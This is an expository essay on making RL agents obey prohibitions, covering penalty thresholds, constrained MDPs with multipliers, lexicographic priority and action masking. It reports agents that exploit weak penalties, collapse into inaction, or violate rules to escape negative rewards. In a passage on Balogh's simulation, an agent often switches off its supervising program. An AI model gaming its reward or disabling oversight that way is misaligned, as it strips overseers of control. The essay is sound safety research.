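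The steep rise comes from discounting. When the agent makes the fatal choice, a penalty 500 steps away counts for only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.66%, of its full size. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces C from 151 to 0.65 at H = 500, but for a forbidden action that takes effect at once, the same change raises the general bound tenfold. A higher γ gives more weight to a distant penalty, but also to the lasting benefits of a violation.

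Thomas and colleagues tested their method with γ = 0.99 and H = 10 on four simulated robots, where a violation meant falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. They recomputed C after every episode from the smallest and largest rewards so far, and they report fewer violations than several earlier methods at comparable reward. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) reuses the same bound for C and also shrinks positive rewards as the estimated probability of failure rises, which warns the agent before it reaches the unsafe state.

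Applying the penalty earlier also means it can be smaller. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) train a classifier to predict how likely an action is to lead to an unsafe state, and subtract λ times this probability from the reward at every step. Their lower bound for λ counts only the steps where the predicted risk is above a threshold η, so each of these steps reduces the reward by at least λη. The bound divides by η for the same reason that we divide by q when violations can go undetected.

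If the risk rises linearly from 0 to 1 over ten steps, with the same rewards and γ as before, the bound on λ is about 4.1 for η = 0.5. It is about 11 for both η = 0.1 and η = 0.9, because the guaranteed penalty per step is small when the threshold is low, and few steps are penalized when it is high. The proof compares unsafe paths with safe paths that receive no penalty, so it assumes the classifier gives no false alarms.

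### The smallest penalty for any task

Sometimes no action is perfectly safe, as for a robot with a worn battery. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) therefore require only that the agent make an unsafe ending as unlikely as the environment permits, whatever rewards the task offers. They look for the smallest penalty that achieves this in undiscounted episodes that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state.

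Their answer depends on two properties of the environment. The *diameter* D is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The *controllability*, here K, is the smallest difference that switching from one policy to another makes to the probability of a safe ending, measured in the state where it matters most. The reward for entering an unsafe state should be just below

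min{ r_min, (r_min − r_max) · D/K }.

The second term comes from comparing a riskier policy with a safer one. The riskier policy can earn at most about D(r_max − r_min) more ordinary reward. Its chance of an unsafe ending is at least K higher, which adds at least K times the penalty to its expected loss. The penalty must therefore exceed the possible gain divided by K, just as it had to exceed the gain divided by q when some violations went unnoticed.

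The paper's example is a chain of four states in which every step gives a reward of −1, the goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away. Without randomness, K = 1 and D = 2. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, the agent goes there, because reaching the goal gives a total of −2. If entering it gives less than −2, the agent walks to the goal. If randomness reduced K to 0.2 and D stayed the same, the formula would require a penalty of 10.

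Two of the claims need qualifying. Read literally, the definition gives K = 0 whenever two different policies are equally safe, such as when there are two safe routes to the goal. The formula makes sense only if K compares policies that differ in risk. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for every task, which cannot be right. An agent next to a goal worth +1 will move to the goal even if entering the lava on its other side carries no penalty. The formula gives a penalty large enough for the worst case, and many tasks need less.

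Computing D and K exactly would require knowing how every policy ends. In practice, the agent tracks its lowest and highest value estimates so far, V_min and V_max, and uses V_min − V_max as the reward for entering an unsafe state (or the lowest reward seen, if that is lower). This treats K as 1. In a random environment, the agent sometimes enters unsafe states by accident, which lowers its value estimates and so makes the next penalty larger.

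They tested this first on a small grid with lava, where reaching the goal earned +1, each step earned −0.1 and a random action replaced the agent's own a quarter of the time. Over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes each, they compared the learned penalty with fixed rewards between −5 and 0 for entering the lava. Large penalties lengthened training and small ones left the agent unsafe, while the learned penalty balanced training time and safety well. When they varied the chance of a random action from 0 to 50%, the agent learned larger penalties in the more random versions.

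In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, and every collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Over ten runs, the agent trained with the learned penalty had far fewer collisions than agents trained with three standard methods, two of which set a separate limit of zero violations, but it also earned less reward. In the original version of the task, where a collision does not end the episode, it explored more safely than the others but struggled to earn high reward while avoiding obstacles. The theory doesn't cover that version because it assumes that unsafe states end the episode.

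The chain example also shows a danger of ending an episode after a violation. If every remaining step has a negative reward, the agent can avoid those rewards by committing the violation. The deterrence threshold accounts for this because the value of the next state is 0 when the episode ends. The gain from the violation is then r(s, a) − V_R(s), which is large if V_R(s) is strongly negative.

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a subtler version of the problem. In the training method it discusses, a violation raises a termination probability δ, and the agent's reward is multiplied by 1 − δ, which shrinks penalties along with everything else. A penalty of 10 becomes 5 at δ = 0.5 and disappears at δ = 1, which corresponds to a serious violation. The paper's remedy is to make every reward term non-negative and to reward the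 desired behaviour instead of penalising its absence, so that a violation can only reduce the agent's reward.

### Penalising the action or the outcome

The example by Besanson appears to contradict the sufficiency condition. However large the finite penalty M, the agent accepts a probability ε of a violation in exchange for a gain G if ε is small enough.

But the penalty M in this example applies only if the violation occurs, so the expected penalty, εM, shrinks towards 0 as ε does. Suppose the designer instead applies a penalty P whenever the agent chooses the risky action, whether or not it goes wrong. The action is then worth (1 − ε)G − P, which is negative for every ε above 0 once P reaches G. For a gain of 3 cans, a penalty of 3 is enough whether the risk is 1% or one in a billion. The sufficiency condition gives the same result, because the safe alternative is worth 0 and the risky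 action leads to nothing of further value.

Besanson's proposed architecture works on actions too. Software checks hard constraints before an action takes effect, using only the current state and the agent's chosen action. That information doesn't determine whether the risky action will go wrong this time, so the software has to block it every time. The example therefore compares penalising an outcome with forbidding an action. If the penalty applied to the action instead of the outcome, a moderate penalty would give the same optimal policy as the block.

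Besanson fixes M and then finds an ε that defeats it. In a particular environment, however, ε is already fixed, and any M above (1 − ε)G/ε deters the agent. For 3 cans and a risk of one in a million, this threshold is about 3 million, which may be impractical but is finite. The example therefore proves that no single penalty on the outcome suits every environment, but not Besanson's stronger proposition that in some environments every finite penalty fails.

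The proposition is still true if the agent can choose how much risk to take. Suppose that at each step a robot drives at a speed v between 0 and 1, earning a reward of v and causing a collision with probability v². If the penalty for a collision is M, the robot maximises v − Mv² by driving at v = 1/(2M). With M = 100, it drives at 0.005 and has a collision in 0.0025% of steps. A larger M slows it further but never stops it, because near zero the risk falls faster than the gain. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on learning under constraints, notes that a smooth penalty function, such as the square of the violation, typically matches the constraint exactly only as its weight goes to infinity, while certain functions with a kink at the constraint boundary can do so at a finite weight. A fixed penalty per forbidden action has such a kink, since the first violation is penalised as much as any other.

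To penalise the action in this example, the designer has to name a speed above which driving is forbidden. The penalty is then easy to calculate, but the designer has to make the difficult judgement of how much risk is acceptable. Even below that speed, the robot may collide. Besanson does not claim that reward functions can never represent a constraint.

### Agents that choose at random

All of these thresholds assume an agent that always takes the action with the highest value. Many training methods instead sample each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where the *temperature* α controls how random the choice is. With two actions whose values differ by a margin m, the agent picks the worse one with probability

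1 / (1 + exp(m/α)).

Suppose the penalty makes the forbidden action worse than the alternative by a margin of 5, and the temperature α is 1. A perfect optimiser would never choose the forbidden action, but this agent still chooses it about 0.7% of the time. Increasing the margin to about 14 reduces the rate to one in a million, though no finite penalty reduces it to zero. The required margin also grows with the temperature. At α = 10, a rate of one in a million requires a margin of about 138.

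In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) study agents that receive a bonus for randomness, known as *entropy regularisation*, in deterministic environments with finitely many states. They prove that no finite penalty makes such an agent completely safe, but that for any tolerance above zero, some finite penalty keeps the probability of every unsafe action below it. Beyond a finite threshold, the agent's most probable action is also safe in every state from which it can still avoid failure. A designer can therefore train the agent with random choices and then deploy a version that always takes the most probable action.

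In a grid world with a cliff, any fixed penalty eventually fails as the temperature rises, so the penalty has to rise with it. But a higher temperature also makes the agent value having many options, so it stays away from the cliff edge, where few actions are safe. A random push is then less likely to send it over. In tests with a simulated pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot, agents trained at higher temperatures withstood more noise in their actions. But some of the hopping robots, trained with a penalty of 500 for entering an unhealthy state, learned to stand still.

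Random exploration is another source of forbidden actions, and it doesn't depend on the penalty. The Q-learning agent in the lava grid chose its action at random in 10% of steps. If one of an agent's four actions is forbidden, this alone selects it in 2.5% of steps. To lower that rate during training, the designer has to reduce the exploration or exclude the forbidden action from it.

### What an oversized penalty does to training

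In theory, a designer who is unsure of the threshold p* can choose a huge penalty, because Massiani and colleagues showed in 2021 that every penalty above p* gives the same optimal policy. They still expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, since very large ones can hamper exploration and make the problem numerically difficult. CSPO reports that large penalty weights can also increase the variance of the gradients and make agents too cautious.

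A very large penalty causes numerical problems in a network that learns values by minimising squared errors. Suppose ordinary errors are about 1 and the agent unexpectedly incurs a penalty of 10,000. The squared error is about 100 million, so this one step contributes as much to the loss as 100 million ordinary steps. The network adjusts to the penalty and loses accuracy on the small differences between allowed actions, which it must represent for the agent to do the task well.

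A large penalty discourages exploration because an untrained agent commits many violations before it learns to avoid them. Suppose a goal worth 1 takes 20 steps to reach, and an untrained agent tries a forbidden door along the way in 5% of steps, or once per trip on average. With a penalty of 100, the trip is worth about −99, while staying at the start is worth 0. A method that evaluates the agent's current behaviour will therefore teach it to stay at the start, even though reaching the goal without touching the door is worth 1. With a penalty of 0.5, the first trips would be worth about 0.5 on average, but an agent that could gain more than 0.5 by opening the door would keep opening it.

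Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, observed this kind of collapse in language-model agents. They reward the agent for completing a task and subtract a penalty for each action that breaks a rule, such as changing a file before reading it. When they removed the completion reward and kept only the penalty, success fell to zero in every training run, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. An agent can fall into this *inaction trap*, as they call it, even when completion is rewarded, if all its early attempts fail and it has only the penalties to learn from.

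Combined with the reward, the penalty worked much better. On a set of command-line tasks, where the penalty applied to destructive commands such as deleting whole directories, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode over five training runs, though this is still well short of a ban. The agents remained active, issuing about 13 productive commands per episode, compared with about 4 without the penalty. The success rate was 10% with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference within the variation between runs. Both rates are so low that the experiment is weak evidence of how much the penalty would hurt a more capable agent's performance.

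Li and Shi recommend penalising specific actions but never a lack of progress, because an agent can most easily avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps at all. They also pair each penalty with a small reward for the compliant alternative, show the agent a few examples of compliant behaviour at the start, and phase out the extra rewards and penalties once it complies. Without the compliance reward and the examples, training did not reliably produce agents that were both successful and compliant.

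Their method also shows why a threshold from theory may not carry over to a training program. It compares several attempts at the same task and normalises the completion rewards and the penalties separately before adding them. If the normalisation divides by the spread of the penalties, as is common in this family of methods, making every penalty ten times larger has no effect, and the relative weight of the two parts matters instead. The scale of the cost also matters in methods that multiply it by a penalty weight. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), a test with a lower cost for falling into holes needed a larger weight to achieve similar results. A published weight is therefore of little use without the scale of the costs and rewards.

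### Recognising the wrong penalty

A designer who plots only the total return after penalties can easily miss that a penalty is too small. If the penalty for searching on a low battery is 2 cans, the robot learns to alternate between rewards of 3 and 1, and the curve rises and levels off as it would in successful training. A plot of violations shows that the robot strands itself every second step, however long it trains. In tasks where a violation ends the episode, another sign that the penalty is too small is high reward in short episodes, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues saw in the three standard methods.

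If the penalty is too large, violations drop early, but the ordinary reward also drops or never rises. Episodes run to their time limit while the agent does very little. Training runs that differ only in their random seed may also produce different behaviour, with some agents completing the task and others standing still. If violations instead settle at a low, steady rate, the penalty may be large enough and the remaining violations may come from random choices. The designer can check this by making the agent always take its most probable action. If the violations stop, a larger penalty is unnecessary.

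Low reward can result from the ban itself as well as from too large a penalty. For the robot, perfect compliance reduces the value of a high battery from 6 to 4. A second agent, trained with the forbidden action removed, provides an estimate of V_R. If the penalised agent earns clearly less than this before penalties are subtracted, the penalty has probably disrupted its training. If it earns clearly more, and the second agent has trained well, the penalised agent must be breaking the rule, since no compliant agent can exceed V_R.

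## Penalties that adjust themselves, and strict priority

A designer who sees in the plots that a penalty is too small can raise it and train the agent again. An algorithm can also adjust the penalty while the agent learns, but then the designer has to specify how many violations are acceptable.

The standard model for this is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). It adds to an MDP a cost c(s, a), recorded separately from the reward, and a *cost budget* d. The agent has to find the policy π that

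maximises J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r(π) is the policy's expected return and J_c(π) its expected cost. To model a forbidden action, the designer sets its cost to 1 and the cost of every other action to 0, so that J_c(π) counts the expected violations.

A budget limits the average number of violations, so with d = 0.01 violations per trip, a robot that breaks the rule on one trip in a hundred is within its budget. Only a budget of zero, which Besanson proposes for hard constraints, amounts to a ban.

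### A budget of 30%

Consider an agent with one state and two actions. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, the risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the budget is 0.3 per step. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, its expected reward and expected cost are both p, so its best choice within the budget is p = 0.3.

No fixed penalty reliably leads the agent to take the risky action 30% of the time. If the agent takes the action with probability p and the penalty is P, its expected reward is p(1 − P). The agent therefore does best by always taking the action if P is below 1, and by never taking it if P is above 1. At exactly P = 1, every p gives an expected reward of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer 30% to always or never. Limiting an action is therefore harder to encode in a fixed reward than forbidding it, which any penalty above 1 does.

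The usual method replaces P with a multiplier λ that the algorithm adjusts. It combines the reward and the budget in one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The agent chooses π to make L as large as possible, and the algorithm chooses λ ≥ 0 to make it as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive and a higher λ lowers L without limit, so the agent can only do well within the budget. For any given λ, this is reward shaping, as Zhang and Guo point out: the agent receives r − λc. The remaining term, λd, does not depend on the policy. The budget therefore affects the agent only through the update of λ:

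λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − d))

The step size η sets how fast the penalty changes. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.5, and the agent settles on its best policy before each update.

| Round | λ | Risky action is worth 1 − λ | Agent chooses | Cost | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Risky | 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Risky | 1 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Risky | 1 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.05 | −0.05 | Safe | 0 | 0.90 |

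Each risky round raises λ by 0.35, and each safe round lowers it by 0.15. After three updates the penalty is large enough to deter the agent, and after the fourth it is too small again. The agent has to choose the risky action in 3 rounds out of 10 to keep λ near 1, since 3 · 0.35 = 7 · 0.15.

The agent therefore meets the budget on average over a long training run. But in any single round it takes the risky action either always or never, so a designer who deploys the policy from the last round gets one of these extremes. To have the agent take the risky action 30% of the time, the designer can save the policies from many rounds and pick one at random for each run.

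### A budget of zero

At d = 0 the measured cost is never below the budget, so λ can never fall. This does no harm as long as the agent violates the rule only when it gains by doing so. The can-collecting robot strands itself every second step, an average cost of 0.5 per step, so λ rises by 0.25 per update. After 12 updates λ reaches 3, the robot's deterrence threshold, and the next violation takes it above 3. The robot then complies and λ stops rising, so the algorithm has found a sufficient penalty without needing the value of V_R.

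But the penalty rose to this level only because the robot stranded itself during training. Since every increase in λ is η times the measured cost, the costs measured during training add up to the final λ divided by η, here 3.25/0.5 = 6.5. With η = 5, λ would go from 0 to 2.5 and then to 5, and the costs would add up to 1. A larger step size therefore means fewer violations during training, but it can leave the penalty far above the threshold. With a budget of zero, no later update lowers the penalty. Starting λ at a high value as a precaution has the same effects.

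Exploration makes λ rise without limit. If random choices alone break the rule in 2.5% of steps, as in the earlier example with four actions, and η is 0.5, λ rises by 0.0125 per update, or 125 over 10,000 updates. The extra penalty prevents none of these violations, but it causes the training problems of an oversized penalty. An agent that samples its actions in proportion to exp(Q/α) commits fewer violations as λ grows, so λ rises more and more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, but still without limit.

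Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), who argue for constraints over fixed penalties in *Position*, note that a multiplier that keeps growing often means the constraint cannot be satisfied. Here λ keeps growing because the agent cannot meet the budget while it explores, even though it could once it stops. The designer can update λ using violations measured in separate test runs without exploration, so that λ stops rising when the agent's deliberate choices comply. Setting the budget slightly above the exploration rate, say at 3%, also lets λ fall again, but this leaves the agent 0.5% for deliberate violations.

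### Fixed penalties and multipliers in training

Ramirez and colleagues give an example with no random choice in which a fixed penalty fails much as it does in the 30% problem. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. The answer is x = arcsin ε. With a fixed penalty c, the task becomes to minimise cos x + c · sin x, and the minimum is at π/2 for every c below 1 and at 0 for every c above 1. At c = 1 these two points tie for the minimum, so no value of c gives the right answer.

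The simple multiplier update does not solve this problem either, because x oscillates or gets stuck at an endpoint. The method found the right x at all eight values of ε, from 0.1 to 0.8, only with damping, which makes the penalty respond to the current violation as well as to accumulated ones.

Reinforcement learning is easier in one respect, because an agent can achieve any weighted average of two policies' expected rewards and costs by choosing between them at random at the start of a run. In a finite MDP, there is therefore a multiplier at which the best policy within the budget is also optimal for the penalised reward. Policies that exceed the budget may be optimal at that multiplier too, as happened at λ = 1.

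In the paper's most detailed comparison, Ramirez and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 400 points, half in each class, and required it to give class 0 an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties between 0 and 100, then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier. None of the fixed penalties came within one percentage point of the target. Penalties up to 1 left the average between 50% and 54%, and the next one, 2.15, raised it to 75%. With a multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes reached 70%, and the five smallest were too slow. The model was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% under the nearest fixed penalty.

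The list of penalties was coarse, though. The successful runs ended with a multiplier of about 1.83, between the tested penalties of 1 and 2.15, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search may well find a suitable penalty. The experiment therefore shows that a step size is easier to tune than a penalty.

In a second task, a neural network had to keep at most half of its weights active. Finding a penalty that brought it within one percentage point of this limit took seven training runs. Training accuracy was at least 99.96% in every run, so missing the limit hardly affected it. Using a multiplier lengthened a single run by about 5% in the first task and 2% in the second.

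Neither task involves reinforcement learning or a budget of zero. Both have a target that a penalty can overshoot, which is when a fixed penalty is hardest to tune. For a ban, any penalty above the threshold gives the right optimum, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether a multiplier would do better. Another of the paper's arguments does apply to bans. A developer can present lowering a penalty weight as routine tuning, but raising a budget from 0 to 0.01 openly relaxes the rule.

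### What a fixed reward cannot express

The 30% limit belongs to a larger class of requirements that no *Markov* reward can capture. A Markov reward depends only on the current step. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe exactly which sets of policies can be the optimal ones under such a reward. Each state must have a set of acceptable actions, and the optimal policies must be all the policies that choose only acceptable actions.

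A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for forbidden ones expresses a ban exactly, because every compliant policy is optimal and no other policy is. This is Oesterle's shaping function with −1 in place of −∞, and such a small penalty is enough only because the agent has no other reward to gain. A reward cannot single out a required mixture of actions in this way. In Skalse and Abate's example, the agent must play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, but any reward that makes this mixture optimal also makes it optimal to play rock every time.

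Rules that link choices in different states also fall outside the class. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, so is going north in some squares and east in others, which breaks the rule. A designer can solve this by adding the agent's previous direction to the state, so that turning becomes an action forbidden in particular states. Using several reward signals can also help. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that a multidimensional reward can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

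Skalse and Abate also want the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. They prove that if any single reward reproduces a ranking based on several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards does. For a constrained problem, the designer therefore only needs to consider the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost. In the 30% example, the correct ranking places policies higher as p rises to 0.3 and lower after that. No fixed P can reproduce this ranking, because p(1 − P) is linear in p and so cannot peak at 0.3.

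By this standard, a finite penalty fails even for a ban. With a penalty of 3.01, the can-collecting robot's best policy obeys the rule and is worth 4 when the battery is high. Always searching, which strands the robot every second step, is worth 3.99, and staying at the charger forever is worth 0. An algorithm that has found only these last two policies will keep always searching, even though it breaks the rule. A larger penalty would reverse the order of these two, but under any finite penalty, a policy that follows the best permitted one and breaks the rule with a small enough probability is still worth nearly 4, so it ranks above staying at the charger.

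Skalse and Abate exempt constraints whose threshold no policy can exceed, arguing that no policy satisfies them. That is true only if every policy falls short of the threshold. The exemption would include a budget of zero violations, which a policy without violations meets exactly, and the designer still wants such policies ranked by their reward.

### Permission first, reward second

To place every compliant policy above every violating one, the designer can rank policies by expected violations, fewest first, and use reward only to break ties. This strict priority ordering is called *lexicographic* because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing the next letter only when the earlier ones match. Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward reproduces it except in degenerate cases, which is consistent with its violation of the continuity axiom. They cite a 2022 learning algorithm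 for it by Skalse, Hammond and colleagues.

An agent can act on this order by keeping two estimates for each action, one of future violations and one of future reward. In each state, it considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the one with the highest expected reward. But noisy estimates are almost never exactly equal. If two equally safe routes have estimates of 0.0011 and 0.0012 violations, the agent takes the first even if the second brings in a hundred times as many cans. The designer therefore has to treat small differences as ties, and within that tolerance the agent can again trade safety for reward. With a tolerance of 0.001 per choice, a thousand choices can add up to one expected violation.

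Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, avoids this by grading harm coarsely. In a small simulated world, an agent can bring water to thirsty people or do a task of its own. An action has grade 1 if the agent can still avoid all harm afterwards, 0.2 if somebody will go without water, and 0 if somebody will drink poisoned water. Estimates that are off by less than 0.1 cannot change the order of these grades. The agent uses its own reward to choose among actions with an estimated grade of at least 0.5. If no action reaches 0.5, it chooses only from those with the highest estimated grade. It therefore still picks the least harmful action in states where a reward of −∞ would make all actions equally bad.

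Balogh's Proposition 1 describes which transformations of an action's value enforce such a priority. Suppose the agent assigns a value to each action, a function transforms these values, and the agent takes the action with the highest result. The function may treat permitted and forbidden actions differently. It guarantees a permitted choice, whatever the original values, if and only if every result that a forbidden action can have is lower than every result that the best permitted action can have. Several cases follow:

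- **Unlimited values.** Subtracting a fixed amount from forbidden actions fails, and so does multiplying their values by a positive fraction, because a large enough value outweighs either.
- **Values between −M and M.** Subtracting c works exactly when c > 2M, since a permitted action may be worth as little as −M and a forbidden one as much as M. Since 2M is the width of this range, the condition matches the general bound for a fixed penalty.
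- **Permitted values left unchanged.** If values can be any real numbers, the only function that works gives every forbidden action −∞.

In the last case, only Oesterle's 0 and −∞ work, but they are applied to the agent's values when it chooses rather than to its reward. If the function may also change the permitted values, finite numbers are enough. Balogh's example uses σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which lies between 0 and 1. A permitted action with value x gets 1 + σ(x) and a forbidden one gets σ(x), so every permitted action ranks above every forbidden one and the permitted actions keep their order. On a computer, rounding can produce ties. In double precision, a permitted action worth −40 and a forbidden one worth 40 both come out as exactly 1. Checking permission first and then comparing values is safer.

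The proposition takes the set of permitted actions as given, and a poorly chosen set can still lead to harm. Balogh also tested an agent that judged only the immediate effect of an action. When the water was poisoned, it put off a request for water, which harmed nobody at that moment but left only harmful options one step later. The priority also covers only the harms the designer has graded. In another simulation, the agent could switch off the program that supervised its training. It often did so when the reward was 6 for its own task and 3 for bringing water.

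### What each method requires and guarantees

An agent trained with a fixed penalty, a multiplier or lexicographic learning may break the rule many times before it learns to comply, unless the designer supplies experience of violations in some other form. Checking which actions are permitted before the agent chooses one can prevent even the first violation, but the designer has to know in advance which actions to permit.

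| Method | The designer supplies | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | A penalty above the deterrence threshold, or the range of the rewards | Violations until the agent learns to avoid the penalty, and further ones from exploration | The optimal policy complies |
| Multiplier | A budget, a way to measure cost, and a step size | Violations while λ rises; their average approaches the budget if λ stays bounded | Saved policies, picked at random, meet the budget on average; the last policy alone may exceed it |
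| Lexicographic learning | A separate cost and a tolerance | Violations until the cost estimates are accurate | As few violations as the environment allows, apart from the tolerance |
| Permission check before each choice | The permitted actions in every state | No violations, if the permissions are correct and also bind exploration | The same as during learning |

For the three methods that learn from violations, the last column assumes that training finds the best policy for the objective. The permission check does not need this assumption, because an agent that has learned its task badly still takes only permitted actions.

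## Removing the action instead of penalising it

A program can check permissions inside the policy itself. In many agents, a neural network gives each action a score, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities. If l(a) is the score of action a, the agent picks it with probability

π(a) = exp(l(a)) / Σ exp(l(b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b. *Masking* tells the agent which actions are allowed before it chooses and gives the others probability zero. With softmax, this takes little more than changing some of the scores.

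### Masking step by step

Suppose the can-collecting robot can also wait. On a low battery, its network scores searching at 2, recharging at 1 and waiting at 0, so without a mask it searches about two thirds of the time. To forbid the search, the program goes through four steps:

1. It sets the score of searching to −∞.
2. It applies softmax. Since exp(−∞) = 0, searching gets probability 0 and the other probabilities add up to 1 again.
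3. It samples an action from these probabilities.
4. It updates the network once it knows the return.

Say the robot samples recharging and gets a return of 1. A *policy-gradient method* raises the score of the chosen action in proportion to the return times one minus its probability, and lowers every other score in proportion to the return times that action's probability. With a step size of 1, the numbers are:

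| | Search | Recharge | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability without the mask | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Probability with the mask | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Change in score | 0 | +0.269 | −0.269 |

With or without the mask, the robot is about 2.7 times as likely to recharge as to wait, so the mask doesn't change its preference between the allowed actions.

Huang and Ontañón (2020) prove in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that this update is the exact policy gradient of the masked policy, even though the mask restricts the choice from outside the network. The policy gradient theorem requires the action probabilities to be differentiable in the network's weights. In a given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The constant has a derivative of zero,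 which is why the score for searching doesn't change. Which scores the mask replaces depends on the state, not on the weights, so the mask acts as a fixed layer of the network.

The proof holds only if the update uses the masked probabilities. With the unmasked probabilities, the same step would lower the score for searching by 0.665 and raise the score for recharging by 0.755, even though the robot could not search.

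Minus infinity works as a score because the exponential function turns it into 0. As a reward, it would enter sums and averages and, through them, the estimates for other states. Two problems remain when it is used as a score. If the mask forbids every action, softmax divides 0 by 0. And some algorithms multiply each probability by its logarithm to measure how random the policy is, which gives 0 · (−∞) for a forbidden action. Huang and Ontañón note that programmers usually insert a large negative number instead, such as −10⁸, whose exponential rounds to 0 on a computer. This solves the second problem but hides the first, because if all scores are −10⁸, softmax gives every action the same probability and the agent picks a forbidden one at random without any error message.

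Q-learning has no softmax, but it can also use a mask. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) applies the mask when the agent explores, when it picks the action with the highest estimated value, and in the maximum over next actions inside the update. The last of these is easy to forget. Suppose the estimate for a low-battery search starts at 10. The robot never makes that search, so it never corrects the estimate, and without a mask in the update, a search on a high battery seems to be worth 3 + 0.5 · 10 = 8 instead of 4. The robot still obeys the ban, but in a larger environment, errors like this would draw an agent towards states that seem valuable only because of a forbidden action.

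### Masking and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent commands a base and a worker. It earns 1 point each time the worker harvests a resource and another when the worker returns it to the base. An action has eight parts, including the map square of the unit to command, what the unit should do, and the square to attack. There are about 2.4 million possible combinations on a 4 × 4 map and about 3 billion on a 24 × 24 map. Most are invalid. Usually only two squares hold a unit that the agent can command, so a randomly chosen square is valid 12.5% of the time on the small map and 0.35% of the time on the large one.

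They trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, for 500,000 steps on each of four map sizes. Some agents had a mask that removed invalid choices of which unit to command and which square to attack. Others had no mask and received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for every invalid action. The table gives the average score over the last ten games, for four training runs per setting.

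| Map | Trained and tested with the mask | Best of the four penalties | Trained with the mask, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

With a mask, the agents found their first reward within 0.1% of the training time on every map. On the 10 × 10 map, the penalised agents took between 1.6% and 3.4% of the training time, and did not improve after that. Agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 solved the smallest map. With a penalty of 1, they scored nothing on that map and made almost no invalid choices, which is the inaction trap that Li and Shi describe. With no penalty, agents on the largest map chose an invalid unit about 198 times in at most 200 steps.

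The agents failed because they spent their training on invalid actions and seldom saw what a valid one could earn. In theory, all four penalties met the deterrence threshold. An invalid action in μRTS only wastes a step, and no reward in the game is negative, so by the rule for rejected actions even a penalty of zero gives the right optimal policy.

The result therefore depends on how much of the action space is forbidden. If only one action in four were forbidden, a penalised agent would still find the valid ones quickly, and a mask would save it much less time. The game also doesn't test whether an agent would take a forbidden action to earn reward, since an invalid move never earns any. Four training runs per setting are few, but the gap between 40 points and 1 is too wide to be due to chance. Hou and colleagues later extended the comparison to algorithms that learn from older data, and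 *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the results were similar.

Huang and Ontañón also tried updating with the unmasked probabilities. Agents trained this way scored about as well as those trained with the correct update on three maps and better on the smallest, where they learned to cross the map for more resources. But their policies changed far more from one update to the next, and on the largest map they took 49% of the training time to reach a good score, compared with 18% for the correct update.

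The last column of the table matters most for a prohibition. Huang and Ontañón read it favourably, because agents whose mask had been removed still played much better than penalised agents on the larger maps. But without the mask, the agents also chose an invalid unit about 129 times per game on the 10 × 10 map and 165 times on the 16 × 16 map. They do this because a masked score gets no gradient in the states where the mask applies, so training never pushes it down. In the example above, the robot's score for searching is still 2 after the update. Without the mask, the robot searches on a low battery 63% of the time, almost as often as before training. A masked agent has not learned the ban, so the designer has to keep the mask in place for as long as the agent runs.

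### Changing the choice afterwards

When designers cannot change the policy, for instance because somebody else built the agent, they can let the agent choose freely and swap a forbidden action for an allowed one before it takes effect. This is called *replacement*. Krasowski and colleagues describe picking the substitute either by drawing an allowed action at random or by calling a failsafe controller, a simple program that always has a safe action ready. They treat *projection* as a separate method, which executes the allowed action closest to the one the agent chose and so needs a measure of distance between actions.

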